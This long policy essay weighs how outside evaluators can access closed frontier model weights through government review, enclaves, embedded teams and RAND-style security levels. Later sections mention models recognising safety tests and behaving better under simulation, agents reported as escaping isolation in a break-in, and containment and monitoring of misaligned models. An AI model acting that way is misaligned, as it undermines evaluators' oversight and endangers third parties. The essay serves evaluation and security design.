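The United States' 2026 arrangements are voluntary and focus on cyberattacks. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order, signed in June, directs three government departments to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, with protections against leaks, dishonest insiders and misuse of intellectual property.

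The order does not let the government require access of any kind, including access to weights. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Google and Microsoft had agreed the month before to give the government access to their models for national security purposes.

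Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the White House finished the review framework on time but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers will use an API, visit the developer or run the weights on a government network. The framework reportedly leaves out open models. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to publish the rules and to say which agencies would make decisions, whether independent experts would take part, and how developers could appeal.

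Campus Technology also points out that the government can pressure developers through contracts, research funding and export controls. A developer that wants to sell to the military may not feel free to refuse. But this works only on companies that want something from the government, and it doesn't help evaluators outside government.

### Public hosting or weights at home

One argument for a public host is independence. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that governments and other third parties have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test. A developer that hosts its own evaluation can read the test if it is willing to attack the machine, and it can end the session early and blame a technical fault. A public host could also give every developer the same hardware, deadlines and rules for releasing results. Results are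 currently hard to compare across companies because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, its members want different things from outside assessments and arrange them differently.

Governments, however, have their own interests. The NSA would help judge a model's hacking abilities, and it also carries out hacking for the US government. A developer might reasonably fear that officials would keep a model or use it for something other than testing. An enclave reduces that risk, because a government host could run only the approved program unless it broke into the machine. At Los Alamos, in contrast, the purpose was to let government scientists use the model.

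The main argument against public hosting is that every extra copy gives thieves another target. elsiejang1 makes this point about American plans to build data centres in partner countries, where local employees or governments might threaten the weights, and concludes that security "reduces to the weakest link". A simple calculation shows how much one weak site matters. Suppose a model runs at four sites, each with a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

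1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.

A fifth site with a 10% chance raises this to

1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.9 = 13.5%.

But an evaluation does not need the weights all year. If the fifth site holds them for three weeks, and thieves are equally likely to succeed in any week, the total chance of theft is only about 4.5%. This assumes the host erases everything afterwards, including the encrypted file.

A public facility could also be safer than the developer's own sites. Los Alamos has guarded nuclear weapons secrets since the 1940s, while some AI companies are only a few years old. But a facility that tested models from five developers would hold all their secrets in one place, making it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

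There is little public analysis of how these risks compare. Hurel and colleagues deliberately left out access by government regulators, so their ratings cannot show whether weights are safer at a government institute than in the developer's own data centre.

For most evaluations, keeping the weights on the developer's machines seems better. It creates no new site to defend, and an enclave gives reasonable protection against accidental leaks of the test. Public hosting is more attractive if the test questions are classified, or if the evaluator has reason to suspect the developer of cheating.

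A compromise would be to keep the machine in the developer's building, in a cage with two locks. The evaluator or a government institute would hold one key and the developer the other, and both would watch the camera recordings. The developer could not open the machine alone, and the weights would never leave the site. The institute would need to inspect the machine before the evaluation, since the developer could already have tampered with it. This would be much cheaper than building a public data centre, though nobody seems to have tried it with a frontier model.

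### Evaluators from other countries

Foreign evaluators complicate every choice of host. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An American national laboratory would be a particularly difficult host, because its classified networks are presumably closed to most foreigners. But the European Commission may need to inspect American models, and the experts it appoints may well be European.

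An enclave can let foreign evaluators receive results without receiving weights. Singapore's institute worked this way in the Gemini pilot, but that was an easy case, because Singapore has good relations with the United States and the model was not one of Google's most valuable. White-box work would be harder, because activations or architectural details might themselves fall under export controls. The evaluator and the developer would have to settle that with lawyers before they approved the program.

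For inspections between rival states, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also proposed leaving the model with its developer. The inspector would use an enclave to confirm that the evaluation was genuine, and the developer would not see which tests it included. The paper estimated this approach was one to four years away and warned that it might require new chips, since nobody knew how well existing ones would resist a determined attacker.

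A Chinese inspector testing an American model on American chips, in a building under American control, would have to trust the United States at almost every step. Moving the machine to China would instead require the Americans to trust China with their weights. For the highest level of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that audits may need teams with members from several countries, security clearances, and tests that destroy some of the hardware to look for tampering. It called that level infeasible in January 2026 and estimated that it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

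## Whether researchers find such environments usable

Very few people have worked in an enclave that held a closed model's weights. The only publicly known cases are the two evaluations in the Gemini pilot, where the evaluators only sent prompts and read answers, which is the easiest kind of work to do in an enclave.

No independent user seems to have published an account of the experience. Google DeepMind's announcement, by Isaac and colleagues, describes how the prompts and weights stayed secret but not how easy the system was to use. The best available evidence comes from interviews with potential users and from researchers who work under similar restrictions on other material.

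### What auditors told OpenMined

A designer who worked on OpenMined's software held interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with nonprofits, AI labs, policy advisers and academic researchers. According to the designer's case study, *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, participants were strongly interested in enclaves but repeatedly found that the technology gave organisations little help in negotiating which code to run or in understanding the attestation report that proves which code is running. A lawyer who has to sign off on a project, for example, probably can't learn much from a report that a security engineer would find informative.

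The designer concluded that most of the friction came from the approval process, uncertainty about how the system would enforce the agreed rules, and security guarantees that people found hard to interpret. Some prototypes addressed these problems. In one, each organisation could read a project's purpose and conditions, discuss it in a chat window and vote on each computation that used its data. Another let evaluators test their code on mock data before submitting it. A third showed non-technical staff how a computation would affect their data and showed evaluators the progress of their requests.

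The case study does not give the number of participants or quote any of them. Most of the conversations took place before anyone could run a language model in a GPU enclave, so participants were largely reacting to an idea. OpenMined makes software for managing approvals, which may have made it more likely to see approvals as the main problem.

In the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, people spent almost all of the 28 minutes preparing and approving the computation. Trask and colleagues wrote afterwards that future research must find ways for organisations to avoid this half-hour process. Beers and Toner likewise argue that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures as well as better infrastructure. Some of the remaining obstacles are mundane. OpenMined has had to work out how two organisations can connect without opening new holes in their firewalls, and what happens when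 they update their software at different times.

### Researchers in other restricted environments

Statistics offices have far more users. Researchers who use the British office accept an average wait of four months for a new project, evidently because they have no other way to get the data.

Evaluators of AI models would find such a wait harder to accept, because a model may have a successor within four months, while a study of last year's earnings is still useful after that delay. METR published summaries of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026. A data centre for weights would therefore have to approve people and methods in advance, so that the wait did not start again with each model. It would also need to allow more software. Economists can do most of their work with standard statistical packages, but interpretability researchers constantly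 write new code and often want to bring in probes they have already trained.

The German trial of remote access to open models more closely resembles the work itself. Participants generally liked running experiments remotely, but downloading activations took a long time and some runs stopped partway. With a closed model, a cap on exports would make downloads slower still. The trial cannot show how researchers would cope with approvals, because nobody had to guard the weights.

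Social media companies offer a different comparison, because the company under study also controls the environment. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow and download public posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds some information, such as how many people viewed a post. But most journalists do not qualify for access, and researchers who want to analyse the data with their own code must do so in a restricted online workspace called a clean room. Many CrowdTangle users objected to the change. As with an enclave on a developer's machines, the company decides who can enter the clean room and which tools they can use. Model weights are much more sensitive than posts, so a developer would probably impose tighter limits than Meta does.

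TikTok's virtual compute environment is closer to the approval process in the enclave pilots. Researchers test their code on a small sample of the data, then submit it to run on the full dataset. TikTok checks the results and releases only aggregates. A researcher who sees something odd in the results has to write new code and repeat the process. But because the sample is real data, it can reveal most of the surprises in the full dataset. A mock model cannot do the same for a closed model, because the two may behave quite differently.

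EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined have also demonstrated a way for outsiders to query a non-public AI training dataset. This helps outsiders check what a model was trained on, but it involves no experiments on the model.

The European Union has tried to reduce the companies' control over such environments. Under its Digital Services Act, approved researchers can seek non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. A national regulator issues the request and sets the conditions, which may include a secure processing environment. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose an alternative. Rules the European Commission adopted in 2025 also limit how far a platform can restrict the researchers' analysis tools.

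These rules were written for platform data, but the arrangement would suit model weights quite well. A developer could raise real security concerns without having the final say. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether an experiment might reveal weights, which is harder than judging whether a table might identify a user.

### A week of interpretability work

Suppose a researcher has a week to find out whether a closed model recognises safety tests. She works on the developer's machine, and nobody checks her code.

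On Monday she trains a probe on a few dozen prompts, and it classifies every test prompt correctly. The perfect score makes her suspicious, and she finds that her test prompts were all longer than the others, so the probe had only learned to measure length. She evens out the lengths and tries again at several layers. On Tuesday a run crashes because the model returned an empty answer, which her code could not handle. On Wednesday she steers the model along the probe's direction and gets gibberish, so she tries weaker settings until the text is readable. On Thursday she notices that the probe behaves strangely on French prompts and writes new code to compare languages. On Friday she repeats her best experiments with fresh prompts.

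Suppose a researcher does 60 runs in 40 hours, or one every 40 minutes, including the time she spends thinking and writing code. Fifteen fail because of errors, 35 repeat an earlier experiment with different settings or prompts, and 10 use new code.

Now suppose that both sides have to approve every run, and that each approval takes half an hour, as in the 2024 rehearsal. If she cannot do anything useful while she waits, each run takes 70 minutes instead of 40. In a 40-hour week she completes

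40 × 60 / 70 ≈ 34 runs.

The approvals also take up 17 hours for at least one reviewer on each side. The developer's reviewer would have to understand both the model and the security risks.

| Arrangement | Approvals for 60 runs | Time for 60 runs | Runs in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 0 | 40 hours | 60 |
| Five minutes for every run | 60 | 45 hours | 53 |
| Half an hour for every run | 60 | 70 hours | 34 |
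| Reviewers meet twice a day and approve one run each time | 60 | 6 weeks | 10 |
| Standing approval for repeats, mock model for debugging | 15 | 47.5 hours | 50 |

The last row assumes that she finds 10 of the 15 errors with the mock model before submitting anything, and that advance approval covers the 35 repeats. She then needs approval only for the 10 runs with new code and the five runs with errors that appear only with the real model.

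The number of runs is a guess, and the half-hour could be too short or too long. Reviewers with real secrets to protect could take much longer than those in the rehearsal, but reviewers who had approved an experiment an hour earlier could probably approve a small change to it in minutes.

How often the reviewers are available matters more than how long each review takes. If they meet only twice a day, she gets through 10 runs in a week even if they approve each one instantly. She could submit several experiments at once, but she often needs the last result to plan the next one. On Monday, for example, she had no reason to check the length of her prompts until the probe did too well. The enclave's slower computing is a smaller problem. If the machine is running for 10 of the 40 minutes, a one-third slowdown adds about three minutes per run.

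Fewer runs also make mistakes more likely. A researcher who waits half a day for each result may skip the check that would have exposed the prompt-length problem, and wrongly report that the model recognises tests.

Approving every run also lets the developer's reviewer see each new version of the evaluator's code and track from day to day what the evaluator suspects, even if the prompts stay encrypted.

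### Outsiders as temporary employees

Several developers have avoided these problems by treating a few selected outsiders almost like staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and other organisations.

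EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team received company equipment and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms in more detail. The team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

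This is far more than evaluators usually get. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, with 10 business days of API access and the model's reasoning visible. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November, went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took eleven weeks and the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. An enclave could not have replaced this work, because much of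 the evidence was about the company rather than the model.

Shorter stays have also produced results. According to METR's *Updates*, the three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March uncovered new vulnerabilities, and so did a similar visit to OpenAI by employees of METR and Redwood Research. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports benefiting from deep access, and credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also says that deeper access makes government testers more effective. AISI and Anthropic both want the collaboration to continue, so they have some reason to praise it, but the vulnerabilities are fairly concrete evidence.

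METR's published findings from these stays cover monitoring, risk and the pace of research, but not weights or activations. It is a safe inference that insiders would also be faster at interpretability, because developers' own researchers already do this work without asking another organisation to approve each run.

### Independence and numbers

The November assessment also shows a limit of outside access, because Anthropic redacted most of its key evidence. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to weigh it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have good reason to want the evidence behind such a wide range, but they cannot see most of it.

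The October terms give Anthropic narrower redaction rights than it had over that assessment, so the embedded team's later reports may be able to include more. How much more depends on what counts as model architecture and which other categories the agreement lists.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw.

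The point about authority seems the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. An enclave would not solve this problem, since a developer can withhold the decryption key as easily as an office pass. It would help more with the social ties, because a program that both sides approved in advance produces the same score whoever runs it, and a second team with no friends at the company could run it again. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

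A more practical limit is the small number of researchers who can work this way. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. Hurel and colleagues report that the British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Thirty assessments as thorough as METR's would take about 16 person-years, and few people have the skills. Companies are also unlikely to give office passes to many doctoral students or to critics they do not know. METR received funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, which puts it in a very different position from most university groups.

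Developers have a security reason to prefer visiting researchers over remote ones. A visitor using a company laptop works under the company's protections, which may be stronger than those of an outside organisation. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its servers. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Making enclaves easier to use

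Standing approval would save the most time. Both sides could approve a class of experiments instead of each run, such as steering at any layer, within a set range of strengths, on up to 1,000 prompts. The enclave would check that each request was within the limits and keep a running total of the output it had released. The researcher could then make her 35 repeat runs without asking anyone, and the developer would not see how her ideas were changing. The developer would need to review the whole class for combinations of experiments that might reveal weights, which could take days, but it could do this before the evaluation began.

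A mock model for debugging is almost as useful and takes the developer very little work to provide. It should imitate the real model's format and its awkward behaviour, such as empty answers, very long answers and answers in unexpected languages. The 2024 rehearsal let researchers use any Python packages in their prototype code. That is sensible for work on a mock, but each package in the final program adds code to review.

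Researchers also need help debugging errors that the real model causes. A reply of "failed" is safe but almost useless. The enclave could instead return one of 20 error types and a line number in the researcher's own code. For a 1,000-line program, that is about 15 bits per error, half as much as the deception probe's three percentages. The two sides would still have to check that a program could not be written to leak secrets by triggering errors, and count these messages towards the limit on exports.

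For new code, a reviewer on duty during working hours would help more than a faster approval form. The contract could require the developer to answer within, say, an hour, and extend the evaluation if the developer missed the deadline. Otherwise, a developer could use up a three-week evaluation by replying slowly.

The usability of enclaves could be tested properly without secret weights. Organisers could hide a flaw in an open model and ask one group of researchers to find it through an enclave that requires approvals, while another group looks for it with unrestricted access to the same model. Comparing how many researchers in each group found the flaw, and how long they took, would give developers and evaluators better evidence than they have now. The researchers should come from outside the organisations that built the enclave.

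## Whether outside access fits the highest security levels for weights

Developers may soon have to guard their weights much more tightly, because a model that can do AI research would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Tighter security usually means giving fewer people access to the weights, so a developer could argue that outside research has to stop once a model becomes important enough.

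### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for weight security. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Each level adds to the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Measures that affect access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, access for relevant staff only, a log of who opened the weights |
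| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a check on stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | A few central copies, narrow interfaces, limits on the number of people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate machines for the weights, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
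| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

Research becomes noticeably harder at SL3, where RAND suggests three ways for staff to work with the weights. They can use a few reviewed functions, such as running the model forwards and passing gradients back. They can run any code on a machine whose total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year. Or they can work freely on a computer with no outside connections, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would let at most 100 people run code under the output limit, 50 use the isolated room and 20 make copies. It notes that popular interpretability software fits none of these arrangements because it gives the user full access to the weights.

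SL4 calls for four independent layers of defence and SL5 for eight, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offers its measures as a rough guide, not a standard, so a developer should not treat the limit of 50 people as a proven threshold.

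### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of such a standard. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The draft's threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

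The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks, each inside a single building. They are not hardware enclaves, although the chips inside them need similar protections. They sit within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. All work that touches the weights, including training, fine-tuning and interpretability, happens inside these enclaves. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

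It is hard to tell how far developers are from this. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers' levels were not public and that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. Any such copy would fall short of SL2. The task force's target date also suggests that no developer had reached SL5 by early 2026. A developer that refuses outside access today because of SL5 is therefore citing a standard it almost certainly does not meet.

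### The argument against outside access

The argument still deserves an answer, since developers may reach these levels within a few years. It goes like this:

1. The top levels require few people and narrow interfaces.
2. Outside research adds people and interfaces.
3. Adding people or interfaces lowers the level of security.
4. Outside research therefore lowers the level of security.

The top levels require few people and narrow interfaces, but RAND's limits apply to the total number of people, regardless of who employs them. If a developer has filled 46 of the 50 places for the isolated room, four evaluators could take the rest. The draft standard also allows for interpretability and fine-tuning, because developers will want to do both at SL5. It has no rules for or against outside evaluators.

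Whether outsiders add an interface depends on how they work. An evaluator who queries a public model through the ordinary API adds no interface, because customers already use that API. An evaluator who works at the developer's research machine adds a person but no interface. Remote white-box access adds an interface, and running the model on another host adds both an interface and a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate access to the computing infrastructure as a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after the agreed end date. They consider infrastructure access the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

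The weakest step is from more people to a lower level. Suppose 50 employees can reach the weights and each has a 0.1% chance per year of working for a foreign intelligence service. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%.

Four evaluators with the same risk would raise this to 5.3%. If each evaluator were five times as risky as an employee, it would be 6.8%, about the same as giving access to 20 more employees. Few developers would say that adding 20 employees had lowered their security level. A single spy also should not be able to steal the weights, since RAND and the draft both require two people to approve sensitive operations.

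A new interface is more worrying than a few new people, because a single flaw in it could let an attacker in. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. The argument against outside access is therefore fairly strong for remote white-box access and extra copies, but weak for a few vetted people using existing routes.

### Vetting outsiders and bringing them in

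The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers. People in the top tier may enter the protected areas unescorted, but only in pairs. Everyone else, including most of the developer's own employees, needs a top-tier escort at all times. A visiting evaluator could also enter with a top-tier escort.

Escorting a visitor for three weeks would take at least 15 working days of a top-tier employee's time. Escorts also log everything the visitor does, so the developer would learn the evaluator's methods. If evaluators instead had to join one of the upper tiers, they would face restrictions on second jobs, which would be awkward for someone who works for a university or tests several companies' models. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who are not US citizens, or whether a private company can vet anyone well enough for SL5 without government help.

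Visitors can also learn secrets other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate set of five security levels for know-how. Some of that know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could put visitors in a separate room, but the visitors would then lose the informal help from employees that makes such visits useful.

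### Using an enclave to expose less

An outsider who works through a hardware enclave can see much less than an employee can. The deception probe described earlier released three percentages, whereas an employee with ordinary interpretability software can read the whole model. If both are equally trustworthy, the employee is the greater risk to the weights.

At SL4, however, RAND requires confidential computing that resists physical attack, and notes that GPU enclaves did not. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips also lack this resistance. At that level an enclave can add to the guards and locked doors but cannot replace them, so the machine would have to stay in a building that already meets SL4. RAND also wants the key that encrypts the weights to be created inside the enclave and never leave it. The evaluation with the measurement 7f3a would not qualify, because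 the developer's key service held the key.

A fixed menu of experiments lets evaluators test a stated claim but makes it hard for them to follow up a surprising result. At SL5, the developer's own researchers would have much the same problem. In the example of a week's interpretability work, 10 of the 60 runs used new code, and under the draft standard each of those runs would have to wait for the code to be tested and signed, whoever wrote it. Outsiders would be at less of a disadvantage than they are now, but only because everyone's research would be slower.

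### Sending results out through a reviewed channel

RAND suggests that an SL4 system's total output in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 137 megabytes a day. The 100 megabytes a day that evaluators received in the earlier example would use nearly three quarters of that.

The limit may have to be lower. RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief might copy only four bits of each weight, or only some of the model's experts. That would reduce the limit to 13.7 megabytes a day. The text of 1,000 answers (2 megabytes) would still fit, as would a large number of probe scores, but the averaged activations from a single layer (16 megabytes) would not.

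RAND's own figures for SL3 show how easily such a limit can be exceeded. RAND suggests a limit of 1% of the model for all approved researchers combined, but it also suggests that each could take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model.

The SL4 allowance of 137 megabytes is about 34 million tokens at four bytes per token, far less than a popular chatbot writes in a day. A developer that serves a model to the public would therefore need a looser limit or many separate installations, each with its own allowance. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were practical. If a developer has already relaxed the limit for its customers, it can hardly cite it as a reason to refuse an evaluator who wants a few megabytes.

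Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the Weight Enclave. Evaluators would then lose one of their best ways to notice that a model suspects it is being tested, unless they could read the reasoning on site or have an approved program search it.

Bringing in test questions creates another, less obvious conflict. The draft standard treats jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) as malicious code. Staff must screen all incoming data for them, including evaluation data and prompts, and people review some or all of what the screening flags. Many good safety tests consist largely of jailbreaks. If the developer's employees read these tests, the evaluation is no longer double-blind.

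A vetted reviewer from outside the company could read the flagged questions instead. Or the developer could exempt prompts that go only to an isolated copy of the model, which it would erase after the test. Screening mainly protects models that do real work, such as writing security software, and the isolated copy wouldn't be used for such work.

### Offering older or smaller models

The draft standard keeps lower-risk models outside the Weight Enclaves. A developer could let outsiders study those models under SL2 or SL3 conditions and reserve SL5 for its best model. This is the cheapest option and has some scientific value. Charnock and colleagues point out that lasting access to a model, even after newer ones replace it, lets other researchers repeat an evaluation and check the result.

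Testing older models is a poor substitute for testing the newest one. Some behaviour, such as recognising when they are being tested, has appeared only in very large models. Results from last year's model also arrive too late to affect the decision to release this year's. Older models are probably best for developing methods and training evaluators, who can then make good use of their limited time with the newest model.

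### Containing the model under test

The attackers discussed so far are people, but a model can also attack from the inside. METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped their supposed isolation.

A hardware enclave would not have prevented this, because it keeps the host out but does not stop a program inside from sending messages over a network. Limits on total output do not help much either, because even under a cap that makes copying the weights take decades, a program can send out a few kilobytes of commands for attacking another company's servers in seconds.

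Double-blind evaluation can make containment harder, because the developer cannot see what its model is doing. In an ordinary test, the developer's staff can watch an agent's actions and stop it. In an enclave, the evaluator would have to do this, and may know much less than the developer about how the model tends to misbehave. Otherwise, both sides would have to approve a monitoring program that could halt the test without revealing the questions.

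Thiergart and colleagues list misaligned models as insider threats, alongside disloyal employees. They expect many of the same defences to work against both, but leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions. One part of their design should already help, because when a model writes and runs its own experiments, the code runs with few privileges on confined machines outside the Weight Enclave, never next to the weights.

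An evaluator could test agents in the same way, with a simulated internet instead of a real one. This would make the test less realistic, and a capable model might notice the simulation and behave better than usual. Question-and-answer tests and most work with probes are much safer because the model has no tools to act with. Developers should therefore not refuse all outside access because of the Hugging Face attack, but they have good reason to insist on containment before anyone tests an agent that can attack computers.

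### Models that never leave the company

Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models were safe to release. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for models used only inside the company. They expect the most valuable models to be used for internal AI research, and their SL5 network has no part that the public can reach. Having no customers would make such a model easier to protect from theft.

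A model kept inside the company would also escape most of the scrutiny that released models get from academics, journalists and customers. The European Commission's powers apply to companies that put a model on the market, so they might not cover an internal one. Evaluators with controlled access might be the only outside check, apart from a government with special powers or an employee who speaks out.

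Any outside access to an internal model adds people who would not otherwise have it, but a few evaluators would add little to the exposure from the company's own employees, who would be using the model every day, perhaps to design its successor. The developer would also have more to hide than with a released model, and less reason to cooperate. Voluntary access may work for a released model because customers want reassurance, an incentive that is missing when the model has no customers.

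### Which access fits which level

The table applies RAND's levels and the draft standard to four kinds of outside access. Neither source contains such a list, so the entries are judgements.

| Level | Questions and answers | Fixed menu of white-box experiments | Evaluator's own code | Copy on another host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1–SL2 | Yes, by API | Yes | Yes, on the developer's servers | Possible, if the host is equally secure |
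| SL3 | Yes, by API with rate limits | Yes | Yes, in an isolated room or under an output limit | Doubtful |
| SL4 | Yes, within the output limit | Probably, on the developer's premises | Only for vetted visitors | Only at a site that meets SL4 |
| SL5 | On site only | Probably, with signed code and summarised results | Only after testing and signing | Practically never |

It is doubtful that keeping a copy of the weights on another host is compatible with SL3, because RAND says that no third-party service should have access to them. RAND may have meant suppliers and software companies rather than evaluators, but a copy on a rented cloud machine would still be hard to reconcile with the rule. A copy at a government laboratory with a classified network would be easier to justify.

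Remote questioning is the least intrusive kind of access and the easiest to offer at the lower security levels, but it is impossible under the draft standard for SL5, which allows no outside connection. At SL5, an evaluator who only wanted to ask questions would have to travel to the building or have someone carry the questions in. Once the evaluator is on site, a fixed menu that includes probes and steering would add fairly little risk, so it would make sense to offer those too.

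Thiergart and colleagues focus on measures that developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and have asked for comments on their draft. A visitors' room, a neutral reviewer for test questions and a signed set of standard experiments would be much easier to include now than to add to a finished SL5 facility.
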